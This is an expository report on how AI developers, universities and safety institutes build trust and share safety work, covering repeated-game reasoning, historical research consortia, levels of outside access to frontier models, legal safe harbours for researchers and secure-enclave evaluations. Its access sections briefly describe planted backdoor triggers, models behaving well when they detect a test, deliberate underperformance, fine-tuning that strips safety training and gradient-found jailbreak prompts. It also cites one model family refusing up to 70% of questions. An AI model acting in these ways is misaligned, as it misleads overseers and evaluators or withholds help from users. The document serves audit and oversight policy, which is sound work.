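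Hafer and colleagues argue that researchers should not assume an imbalance of power is bad. A university researcher can do almost nothing to get a developer to join a network, but a government may be able to bring one in. If it does, the researcher, who is the weakest member, benefits from the imbalance. But the researcher also comes to depend on the government, which could later lose interest or change the network's aims, as members of the American consortium discovered in 2025.

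### Why the studies cannot settle the cause

Governments tend to mandate networks where cooperation is already poor or the problem is unusually hard. Sullivan and colleagues found that authorities require collaboration to deal with complex problems, and many of the forums that Ansell and Gash examined came after other approaches had failed.

Suppose ten regions are each scored out of ten for how well their health services cooperate. Five regions score 7 and five score 3. The government orders the weaker five to form networks, and their scores rise to 5. A researcher who later compares the two groups might conclude that the mandate did harm, because the regions with mandated networks score 5 and the others score 7. In fact, the mandate raised scores by two points. The researcher could avoid this error by comparing regions that had similar scores before the mandate.

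Trust and success are just as hard to separate. Partners who trust each other may share more and get better results, but good results also give them a reason to trust each other. Ansell and Gash describe this as a cycle in which early gains build trust and commitment. If someone measures trust only at the end, it will seem to have caused a project's success, even if the partners began as strangers.

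Most of the evidence also relies on what participants say about their own projects. Someone who enjoyed a project may rate both their colleagues and the results highly, so trust and good results would appear connected even if trust had no effect on the work. Ansell and Gash found very few studies that evaluated what a collaboration had achieved for policy or management. Most looked at whether people had negotiated in good faith, reached agreement and felt satisfied with the process. An AI safety network could meet all of these criteria and still miss a dangerous fault in a model.

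The three explanations also overlap. A mandate may add members who have never met, which both lowers average trust and raises the number of pairs of members. Distrustful partners want longer contracts and more meetings, so coordinating them takes more work. A busy coordinator may not have time to introduce people properly, which leaves them little chance to learn whether they can trust each other.

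The difficulty of coordinating has the strongest support of the three explanations, because Cummings and Kiesler found it in a large set of projects that nobody had mandated. The evidence that trust helps is fairly consistent but relies heavily on participants' opinions. There is little good evidence that compulsion alone does harm. It remains plausible that imposed networks underdeliver when trust is missing, but voluntary networks without trust might underdeliver just as much, and no one has compared the two.

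A funder could learn more at modest cost. Ansell and Gash suggest surveying participants before and after a collaboration, and comparing independent collaborations under the same programme. A funder with more good applications than it can support could also fund twenty small consortia, give a paid coordinator to ten chosen at random, and ask outside experts to judge the results without knowing which consortia had a coordinator. It could not assign trust at random, but before the partners first met, it could ask them how much they trusted each other.

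## What makes partners trust each other enough to share?

Partners who hardly know each other may still keep a bargain if each expects to need the other again. Economists study such bargains as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice in every round. Suppose that every few months a developer and a university group swap what they have learned about faults in AI models. The payoffs in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real partners.

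Suppose that each partner gains 3 in a round when both share. If one takes the other's findings and gives nothing back, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. If they exchange nothing, each gains 1 from its own work. Suppose also that cheating ends the exchange for good, so both get 1 in every later round.

A cheat gains an extra 2 now and loses 2 in each round afterwards. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the weight it puts on the next round. At a weight of 0.5, the next round counts half as much as this one, the round after that a quarter, and so on. Those fractions add up to 1, so the future loss is worth exactly the 2 that cheating brings today. Sharing therefore lasts if the weight is at least

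(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

Now suppose both partners use a weight of 0.6. The weights on later rounds add up to 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + ... = 1.5. The future loss is then worth 3, more than the 2 a partner would gain by cheating, so ordinary exchanges continue.

But suppose the partners open with an exchange at double the usual stakes, perhaps because the developer hands over its complete records of failed safeguards. Sharing then pays 6 and taking pays 10, so a partner who cheats gains 4 and still loses only 3 afterwards. The exchange fails, although both partners would have been better off sharing. For it to succeed, they would have to give the future a weight of two thirds, which raises the later loss to 4, equal to the gain from cheating.

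Partners should therefore start small. An opening exchange at half the usual stakes needs a weight of only one third. They can raise the stakes later, as long as the exchanges that follow are worth as much. If every payoff doubles permanently, the required weight returns to 0.5. The danger is a single exchange worth far more than anything after it.

The weight also includes the chance that there will be a next round. If a developer values the next round at 0.9 of this one but sees only an even chance that the institute will still be there, its weight is 0.45, and it stops sharing even if the institute's staff are honest. We should expect less sharing when a partner may soon be abolished or renamed. Renaming matters because it often brings new managers with new orders, who may not honour old promises. The American institute has changed its name and director, so its partners have reason to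 wonder who will be keeping their secrets next year.

Other changes to the payoffs matter too:

| Situation | Both share | Take without giving | No exchange | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| A contract makes cheating less profitable | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.33 |
| The partners have more useful things to share | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| The partners can do well alone | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.67 |

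The example assumes that partners notice cheating. A university can't easily tell whether a developer has shared all its failures or only the mild ones, and unnoticed cheating does not end the exchange. Real partners need ways to check on each other. The example also leaves out that most partners learn about each other as they go.

### How trust changed in an Irish drug network

*Establishing successful university–industry collaborations* (O'Dwyer, Filieri and O'Malley, 2022) follows the Solid State Pharmaceutical Cluster in Ireland, a network of five universities and nine multinational drug companies that started with very little trust. The network studied crystallisation, the step in which a drug forms a solid. Companies had trouble reproducing this step reliably. The companies competed with each other, and makers of patented drugs looked down on makers of generic ones. Academics were reluctant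 to work with others in their own speciality.

The researchers interviewed 18 founding members, 11 from companies and seven from universities, and divided the network's history into four phases. Partners trusted each other's competence before they trusted each other's good faith.

| Phase | Main obstacle | Basis of trust | What moved the network on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before year 1 | Strong fear of leaking knowledge | The competence of one well-known academic | The prospect of a government grant |
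| Years 1–3 | No agreement on intellectual property | The partners' reputations | Equal funding and a project on a generic compound |
| Years 4–7 | Moderate fear of leaking knowledge | Experience of each other's integrity | A signed agreement, training and joint projects |
| Year 8 onwards | Not specified | Not specified | New members and much more money |

Companies joined because they respected the academic who led the bid, and they did not yet have to trust each other. Trust mattered more once they began to share practical knowledge that patents don't protect. By then they had spent several years in meetings and workshops together. They still feared leaks, but less than before.

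The network started with €7.7 million from the Irish government and later received another €40 million, a quarter of it from companies. The corporate funding is decent evidence that companies found the work useful. But this is one successful case, and O'Dwyer and colleagues would like to see it compared with networks that failed. Interviews with the network's founders also can't show whether trust caused its success.

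The study describes a sector with no history of collaboration, but one company member said that many of the partners had already worked together in a business association's research group and were comfortable with each other. A network of strangers might have needed longer to trust each other.

### Rivals who found something they could share

Fourteen American chipmakers formed the research consortium SEMATECH in 1987, when they were losing their markets to Japanese companies. The US government contributed up to $100 million a year, about half the budget. A 1984 law had already reduced the legal risk for competitors that did research together.

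SEMATECH started slowly. At a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*, Gordon Moore of Intel recalled that some members expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing. SEMATECH had no full-time leader at first, and it spent heavily on production lines but made little progress.

SEMATECH also asked its members at first to share their manufacturing processes. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) reports that the companies did not want to show each other these processes, on which their sales depended. In its second year SEMATECH turned to projects with the suppliers of chipmaking machines. All the members bought such machines, so each could gain from a better one without revealing how it would use the machine. Spending on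 these projects rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991.

This solution worried suppliers, who feared that their secrets would reach competing suppliers, so SEMATECH moved most of the equipment projects to the suppliers' sites and generally let them own the results. Three chipmakers left the consortium in 1992 and 1993, complaining that it had given up its original aim and was handing cash to equipment companies.

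Moore thought SEMATECH's forum for open discussion was one of its main contributions. The companies found they were working on much the same problems and could avoid some duplicate research and dead ends. If he is right, members should have been able to get the same results while spending less on research.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested this with financial data on 71 American semiconductor companies, six of them founding members of SEMATECH. They compared members with non-members, allowing for lasting differences between companies and for changes that affected the whole industry. They estimated that membership cut members' total research spending by about $300 million a year, and concluded that members had probably shared results and avoided duplicating research.

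Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, object that the effect had only marginal statistical significance. They add that companies which plan their research budgets together may spend less for other reasons, so lower spending doesn't prove that they shared more. When the subsidy ended in 1996, members kept paying, and paid more than before, which is better evidence that they valued the consortium.

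Even so, the rivals learned to cooperate only on machines and standards, and they competed as hard as ever on their own processes and products. Frontier developers could similarly share methods of testing safeguards before sharing how the safeguards work.

### Small first projects

The Irish network needed to start before its members had agreed on intellectual property, so it began with a generic compound that no company owned. Nobody could lose a valuable secret by working on it, and the companies could see how the academics worked before bringing in their own problems.

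SEMATECH's first international project was also modest. Thirteen chipmakers from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan wanted to test machines for larger silicon wafers. Early plans were for up to $100 million a year, but the companies chose an 18-month project for $26 million, about $2 million each. They later extended it at about $24 million a year. Ham and colleagues say the members preferred a cheaper project, so the small start may have had more to do with cost than trust.

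OpenAI and Anthropic took a small first step in the early summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. Both published their findings in August. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards for the tests, giving its competitor more access than an ordinary customer gets, but neither had to show an unreleased model.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted. In tests for made-up facts, Anthropic's models avoided many errors by refusing to answer up to 70% of the questions.

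The exercise gave each company tests that it had not designed around its own models. The exercise's effect on safety is unknown. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 improved on some of the same weaknesses, but the model came out in the same month as the results, probably too soon for the exercise to have made much difference.

Anthropic and OpenAI published their findings despite a dispute. At the start of August, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's general access to its Claude models, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking the terms of service, but said that access for safety tests would continue. So two rivals can keep a limited agreement while distrusting each other on other matters.

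The exchange has grown slowly. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies were close to a new agreement in September 2026, while Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* describes them as still negotiating. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, the agreement would be legally binding but cover only commercially available models, so the companies would be risking little more than they did in the first exchange over a year earlier.

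OpenAI also said that month that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports. OpenAI's policy chief gave no details of the work, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), so it is unclear whether the three companies are exchanging anything sensitive.

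### Written terms

A contract can make cheating less profitable and define what counts as cheating. For example, under the terms Rai reports, OpenAI and Anthropic would agree not to keep data from their tests. Without this promise, each company might worry that the other would use the test answers to improve its own models.

In the Irish network, the companies and their lawyers helped write the agreement on intellectual property, which one company director called unusual and good. The members were probably more willing to keep rules they had helped write. But the agreement took about three years, and a frontier developer would replace its models several times in that period.

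Partners still seem to need such an agreement even when there is goodwill between them. O'Dwyer and colleagues cite a large survey of British companies in which those that had worked with universities before saw fewer problems over aims and methods, but no fewer over intellectual property. Companies that trusted their academic partners saw fewer problems of both kinds.

Partners also need to agree on terms for publication. *Overcoming Barriers to Collaborative Research* (National Research Council, 1999) summarises a 1998 workshop of American companies and universities, where participants reported that many universities accepted a publication delay of 60 to 90 days. Some allowed no delay. One allowed up to two years if no graduate students were involved and junior staff had signed a statement that they understood the policy.

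Delaying publication by 60 to 90 days could give a developer time to repair a fault before attackers read about it. The terms should set a fixed end date, whether or not the repair is finished, since a company that can extend the delay indefinitely controls what academics publish.

Eugene Slowinski of Rutgers University also suggested at the workshop that, before signing, partners write down who in each organisation has an interest in the project, how each makes decisions, and what each expects the other to contribute. With such a list, SEMATECH's members might have found out in a week that they expected different things, instead of after they had paid for production lines. These are the views of experienced people, though, and the workshop did not measure whether partnerships that followed the advice did better.

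Terms can also be too elaborate. Economist David Mowery's 1998 essay *Collaborative R&D*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes agreements between companies and an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Negotiations over intellectual property often delayed the work, although most of the companies he studied were not particularly interested in patents. A university and a developer that want to study a model's faults may have little to patent, so they could negotiate confidentiality, data and publication first and leave patents for later.

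One of the terms SEMATECH had to relax made suppliers wait a year before selling non-members the equipment they had developed with its help. Suppliers and outsiders objected strongly, and SEMATECH suspended the rule in late 1991. The requirement that members give two years' notice before leaving was easier to defend, because it kept a company from taking what it wanted and then no longer paying the next month.

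### People who move between partners

The Irish network hired a project manager who had worked in both industry and universities. A scientist at one of the companies thought the project's most important lesson was the value of having such people, because they could explain industry's needs to academics in terms both sides understood. The manager found companies suspicious of academia when he arrived. He brought training to three places convenient for the companies, and their staff spent about 200 working days in training in the first year.

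The network also sent doctoral students and researchers into company laboratories for three months at a time. They learned how drugs are manufactured and worked on the company's problems. The companies could see whether the visitors were competent and discreet before trusting them with more.

SEMATECH relied on secondments even more. About 220 of its 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies, for between six and 30 months. In a government survey cited by Irwin and Klenow, several executives said technology had spread most easily through personal contact. An engineer who has used a method for a year knows where it tends to go wrong, which a written report may leave out.

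Secondments favour large organisations. Many smaller chipmakers said they could not spare their best engineers to work in Texas for a year or more, or afford the minimum dues of $1 million. A university group with three senior researchers would have the same problem. It might be able to send someone for three months if a sponsor paid for a replacement.

The people on loan also take a risk with their careers. Boundary spanners in English health research often had no obvious next post. Participants at the American workshop described a young academic whose work on a joint project had probably damaged her chances of tenure. They recommended that universities ask industrial partners for an assessment when deciding on promotion, and that companies include joint work in their staff's performance reviews.

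A host may also hire the visitor. Universities at the workshop complained that companies had hired students in the middle of their degrees. Frontier developers can pay far more than universities, so a secondment agreement in AI safety should probably bar the host from recruiting the visitor for a period. Otherwise, a university that loses its best researcher to a host may not lend another.

### A broker the members accept

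Partners can tell a neutral broker things they would not tell each other, and the broker can propose a bargain that benefits everyone. In the Irish network, the leading academic did much of the brokering, although he belonged to one of the five universities and so was not strictly neutral. He made himself acceptable by dividing the grant equally among the academic groups. Each got similar equipment and a similar number of staff, and several members said this made them feel like equal partners.

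Equal shares can be wasteful if one group has much more to do than another. But a leader who gives his own university the largest share may lose the cooperation of the other four, which could hurt the network more than the waste would.

A government can be a broker too, especially if it brings money. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who introduced the symposium on SEMATECH, thought the consortium would probably not have formed without the government. In his view, its participation added urgency and made most companies feel that staying out was too risky. There is no way to test whether the consortium would have formed in 1987 without the subsidy.

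The UK's AI Security Institute is well placed to act as a broker between developers because it has tested the safeguards of both Anthropic and OpenAI. It could tell all developers about a general kind of weakness without revealing whose product had it. But developers would stop confiding in the institute if it revealed a company's name, and because there are so few leading developers, they might guess the name from the technical details.

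### Shared tools

The institute has already given developers and academics a common tool, Inspect, for testing AI models. It published the software in May 2024 for anyone to use and change free of charge. A test in Inspect has a set of questions or tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them, and a method of scoring the results. The software also records what the model did. A researcher can run the same test on another model by changing little more than the model's name.

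Partners can share a test without sharing everything else. An academic can write a test and give it to a developer, which can run it on an unreleased model inside the company. The developer then sends back the scores, or the full records if it trusts the academic enough. An institute with access to the model can later run the same test to check the scores.

Inspect has spread well beyond the institute. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, stopped developing its own testing software and switched to Inspect. Outside contributors have helped build a public collection of more than 100 tests for it. Sharing one tool saves work and makes results easier to compare, but nobody has shown how many dangerous faults people found with Inspect that they would have missed with other software.

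The semiconductor companies got a clearer benefit from common standards. When the industry moved to 200-millimetre wafers, it ended up with ten different systems for carrying them, and chipmakers had to build special connections or buy from fewer suppliers. For the next size, two consortia covering more than 20 companies agreed in advance to accept only two systems.

An error in a common tool can affect everyone's results in the same way, though outsiders can at least look for it if the software is open. Inspect also doesn't give academics access to models. It makes sharing easier for partners who are willing to share, and a cautious developer can readily agree to use it as a first step.

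### An agenda written together

Besides their scientific interest in crystals, the Irish partners all wanted the drug multinationals to stay in Ireland, which mattered to the academics' funding and the local managers' jobs. They then chose a problem that all the companies had and that each university could approach with different skills. Academics were more willing to share because their knowledge complemented each other's rather than competing with it.

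SEMATECH's members agreed to work together before they agreed on what to do. They eventually found an agenda that most of them supported, but three companies that preferred the old one left. Moore was disappointed that hardly any new American chipmakers joined, even though their number had grown rapidly. An agenda that suits the founders may offer newcomers little, particularly if the largest members have the most influence over it.

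Mowery warns of a different risk, which is that a whole industry following one agenda may overlook better ideas, even though it saves money. The risk is greatest in a young field where nobody yet knows which approach will work. AI safety is such a field, so a joint agenda should leave some money for research that most members think is mistaken.

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025) is the broadest attempt so far at a common research agenda for AI safety. It came out of an April 2025 meeting in Singapore of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including academics and staff of frontier developers and safety institutes. Researchers from both the United States and China took part, and Singapore was a convenient host because it has good relations with both countries.

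The document sorts technical research into assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that behave as intended, and keeping control of them once they are in use. It also identifies subjects that competitors have a common interest in researching, because the results would make everyone safer without giving anyone much commercial advantage. The chipmakers learned something similar when they shifted their focus from their own processes to their suppliers' machines.

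The Consensus came with no funding and is not binding. Its breadth makes it less likely to steer the field toward a single approach, but also means that most existing safety research already fits it. No published evaluation shows that a developer or funder changed its plans because of it, or that people who met in Singapore later shared more with each other.

A group of four or five partners could write a much narrower agreement. They might choose one way to measure how often a safeguard fails and set a date by which each partner will have tried it on a model that is already public. Within a year, all of them would know which partners had done the work.

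## Why is it hard to give outside researchers access to frontier models?

Partners testing a safeguard on a public model need only ordinary accounts. They can send it a thousand forbidden questions and count how many it answers. They can't learn from this whether the model would be dangerous without the safeguard, or whether it behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. Finding out requires access that developers rarely give to outsiders, partly for good reasons.

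### What each kind of access can show

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses its weights to process the text so far through many layers of calculation, producing a probability for every possible next token. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. They can fine-tune a finished model by training it a little further on new examples.

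A developer can open any of this to outsiders and keep the rest closed:

| Access | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts through a public service | How often does the product answer a known set of harmful questions? | Did the model refuse, or did a separate filter block the answer? |
| Prompts with safeguards reduced | Can the model do a dangerous task when it is willing to try? | How often would the public version give the same help? |
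| Output probabilities | How likely is one particular rare answer? | What inside the model makes that answer likely? |
| Fine-tuning | Can a little extra training bring back an ability the developer tried to remove? | How did the model acquire the ability? |
| Internal activations, reading only | Does the model internally distinguish a test from real use? | Is that why it behaves well? |
| Weights | Does changing one part of the model stop a harmful behaviour? | Has the model slipped past its controls inside the company? |
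| Records of training and incidents | What has gone wrong before, and what did the developer do about it? | Will the repaired model fail in a new way? |

Access generally becomes more sensitive further down the table. Records are a special case because a company could share them without giving anyone access to the model.

Researchers often use three broader labels for access: black-box (prompts and answers only), white-box (everything inside the model) and grey-box (something in between). They don't always draw the boundaries in the same place. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats fine-tuning as white-box, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box. A company's promise of "grey-box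 access" is therefore unclear unless the company lists what that includes.

Output probabilities show how much a modest step can save. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. The chance of not seeing it in n attempts is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% only after about 3,000 attempts. A tester who can look up the probability of each token can calculate the figure instead. If the answer is four tokens long and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05 in turn, the chance of the whole answer is

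0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.001

The calculation covers only that exact wording, though, and a model can give the same recipe in many different words.

Testers also need time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, testers can run the tests they already have but can hardly design new ones. They might not even get fine-tuning to work, because finding suitable settings can take weeks or months, as Casper and colleagues point out. A developer could save them much of this work by sharing its own code and settings.

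### Are prompts enough for a safety audit?

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit requires more than prompting the model. Testers can't try every possible prompt, so they choose the ones they expect to matter and can miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. For example, a model may have a backdoor, such as a phrase planted in its training data to make it misbehave, and it will pass the audit if testers never type that phrase.

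Testers who can only prompt a product also can't study its parts separately. They may conclude that the model is cautious when a filter alone blocked the response. And a developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

Testers who can only prompt a model have to find a prompt that works by trial and error. White-box access gives them a better way to search, because software can use the model's internals to calculate gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. The prompts found this way often look like gibberish, so a person would be very unlikely to think of them.

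Activations can provide a different kind of evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to the user's politics. A hundred even-handed answers would be mildly reassuring, but it would be much more reassuring if nobody could tell from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, because the model would then have nothing to adapt to.

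*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, which lets auditors prompt a model and see how it would actually behave. Auditors can use the same method on any model, however it works inside, and black-box access carries less risk than the stronger forms. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since they want auditors to have stronger access in addition to prompts.

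Casper and colleagues make their strongest case for access that allows fine-tuning and gradient-based attacks. They cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training, a weakness that prompting would not have revealed. Their case for letting researchers read activations depends more on future progress. They acknowledge that the methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

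Prompts can be enough to prove that a model is dangerous. When GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK institute's simulated network in all 12 attempts, the result was convincing without access to the model's internals. If it had failed all 12, the institute would have had to ask whether the model lacked the ability, needed better tools or was deliberately underperforming. Prompts alone may not distinguish between these explanations, so an auditor who declares a model safe should always say what access they had.

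### Theft, misuse, secrets, privacy and cost

Sharing a model's weights gives away the whole model, and more limited access can also leak information about it. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that outsiders can work out details of a model's size and design from its output probabilities. Activations and gradients may let them reconstruct some of the weights. A developer therefore needs an expert to check each unusual request, and that expert is probably busy with other work.

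Misuse is a separate danger. A model without safeguards will help anyone with access, including an evaluator who wants to carry out a cyberattack. Honest evaluators can also do harm by being careless with their notes, which may contain a working method for getting around the safeguards that an attacker could use on the public version.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets. A detailed account of the training data could help a competitor copy how a model was trained, and evaluators who work for several developers may carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater risk, because developers regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

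User privacy mainly limits access to records. Incident logs may contain things that people told a chatbot in confidence, and removing their names doesn't always hide who they are. But privacy is a weak reason to refuse access to the model itself, since researchers can write their own prompts.

Even a willing company needs employees to spend time setting up accounts, answering questions and supervising the work, often in the busy weeks before a release. A longer test may also delay the release, or the company may keep changing the model until the testers' version no longer matches the one it sells.

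The risk of theft justifies keeping a model's weights on the developer's computers. It is a much weaker reason to stop researchers from fine-tuning the model or reading its activations on those computers, under supervision and with a record of every request. A company can also invite researchers to work in a secure room. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. But those inspectors are backed by international agreements, and Casper and colleagues aren't sure a developer could hold visiting auditors to its rules as firmly as its own staff.

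Security specialists, who have little reason to understate the risk of leaks, have reached a similar view. The defence think tank RUSI brought together experts from developers, evaluators and the security profession. The resulting paper, *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), recommends first of all that security concerns should not hinder safety-critical evaluation.

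Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the level of access to the model's risk. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a model far more capable than its predecessor might justify white-box access. This would save a lot of work on routine releases. But someone has to know how capable a model is before deciding how closely to examine it, and at that point only the developer knows.

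Outsiders with deeper access will find more faults, some of them embarrassing. This gives developers another reason to refuse access, though they are unlikely to state it. The safeguards against leaks don't address this concern, so a company might still refuse access after researchers have met all its stated objections.

### The legal risk of testing without permission

A researcher who can't get permission can still buy an account and start testing, but this often breaks the terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms prohibited much of this work, including attempts to get round safeguards. The companies wrote these terms to stop malicious users, but the terms also apply to researchers.

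In the United States, a company could sue over a breach under two laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue people who use its computers without authorisation or go beyond what it authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue people who get round technical protections on copyrighted works. It is not obvious how either law applies when a researcher enters a prompt through the interface the company provided, but does so to get something the company tried to withhold.

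Some violations of either law are also crimes. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of the security company HackerOne, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). Someone who shows that a chatbot encourages self-harm, for instance, has not found a security flaw in the usual sense. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing.

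In AI, the harm to researchers that Longpre and colleagues document is the loss of accounts. Their examples of legal action come from computer security and social media. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's authors, after he investigated whether its image generator was plagiarising other people's work. When companies suspend accounts without a refund, the losses quickly add up to hundreds of dollars.

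A university group may fear having its account suspended more than it fears a lawsuit, because its other projects can depend on the same account. Longpre and colleagues say that some researchers avoid the most sensitive subjects or share their findings only with close contacts. Nobody knows how common this is. Their evidence comes from informal conversations with people who went ahead with such research, so it leaves out anyone who gave up.

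### A promise not to sue or suspend

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to offer researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company would not sue researchers who test its released models in good faith and follow its published rules. The company would treat their work as authorised and waive any terms that forbid it. Under the technical one, the company would try not to suspend their accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake.

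In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the rules cover, leave other people's data alone and report flaws promptly. They would also have to keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The most important condition is about who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves, so either could withdraw protection from a researcher who had embarrassed it. Under the proposal, researchers would have to be able to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary.

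A criminal could also claim to be doing research. The legal promise handles this fairly well, because it protects only people who followed the rules, and a criminal is unlikely to send the company a report. Suspensions are harder because the company has to act before it knows whether the user is a researcher or a criminal. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers and give them traceable access keys. The university would be responsible for any misuse, though, so it might approve only cautious projects.

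A safe harbour also does little to help a researcher whose discovery affects several companies. Casper and colleagues describe attacks that researchers developed on an openly available model and that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Someone who discovers such an attack has to report it to each company separately, and Longpre and colleagues found that companies differed greatly in their procedures and how likely they were to reply. A common form and a single address for reports would help.

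OpenAI read a draft of the paper and adopted part of the proposal before publication. It extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the exact scope remained unclear. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes through which outsiders report flaws to companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree not to sue over good-faith research and to support researchers if someone else sues them. The announcement named no adopters. It listed Anthropic among HackerOne's customers, but customers have not necessarily adopted the safe harbour.

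According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's own policy was narrower. The company defined good-faith research as testing done only to find a reportable vulnerability. It supported researchers' right to publish but asked them to coordinate the timing with the company. OpenAI's partial change in 2024 is still the clearest known case of a frontier developer adopting the idea.

### Sending the test to the model

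Even with full legal protection, a researcher has only the access a customer has. *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) proposes giving researchers only the access their work requires, through a controlled channel. For example, someone studying rare answers might get output probabilities but not activations. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests special logins for researchers and a neutral third party that could decide which uses of a model to permit.

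In the strictest form of structured access, the developer gives researchers a mock version of the model with the same controls but none of the secrets. The researchers write their test on the mock version and submit the program, which then runs on the real model. They never handle the real model themselves, and they receive only approved results.

This protects the developer's secrets but exposes the researcher's test questions, which may end up in a later model's training data, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong signs of such leaks in about half of 31 models.

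Their solution uses a secure enclave, a protected computer environment in which the chip encrypts everything in memory. Even the owner of the machine can't read it. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running, and this changes if anyone alters the software. A test then works as follows:

1. The developer prepares the model and the evaluator prepares the questions. They can exchange mock versions so that each writes code that fits the other's.
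2. One of them rents a computer with an enclave and starts it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Both obtain the signed fingerprint and check that it matches the software they expect.
4. Each uploads its code and secret material in encrypted form.
5. Each reviews the other's code. Either may hide a passage that contains secrets, provided that a checking program confirms the passage uses only approved functions that cannot send data out.
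6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test, gives the result to whoever they agreed should have it, and shuts down.

The human review matters as much as the encryption, because without it a researcher could submit a program that prints out the weights as its "result". Both sides also have to trust that the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company won't collude against them.

### What the pilots achieved

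OpenMined, the non-profit that develops the software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the test put no secrets at risk, because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. Writing and approving the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. The computers needed only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so the participants spent nearly 27 minutes agreeing on a tiny test.

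In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined on evaluations in which the data, the model or the test must stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the work will inform voluntary standards but doesn't name a developer or a model. The agreement is therefore a plan for research and does not yet give anyone access.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test in which both sides had real secrets, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions that no model had ever processed. The questions came from MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran its own private test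 on harmful content in the Singaporean context.

The technical report describes the arrangement's weaknesses. Some of Google's code remained proprietary, so the evaluators could not inspect everything, and AVERI accepted this. Google's services also signed and verified the enclave's fingerprint, and the enclave ran on Google's cloud. The evaluators therefore still had to trust the company whose model they were testing, whereas in theory neither side has to trust the other. Even so, it would have been much harder for Google to see the questions by accident than in an ordinary test.

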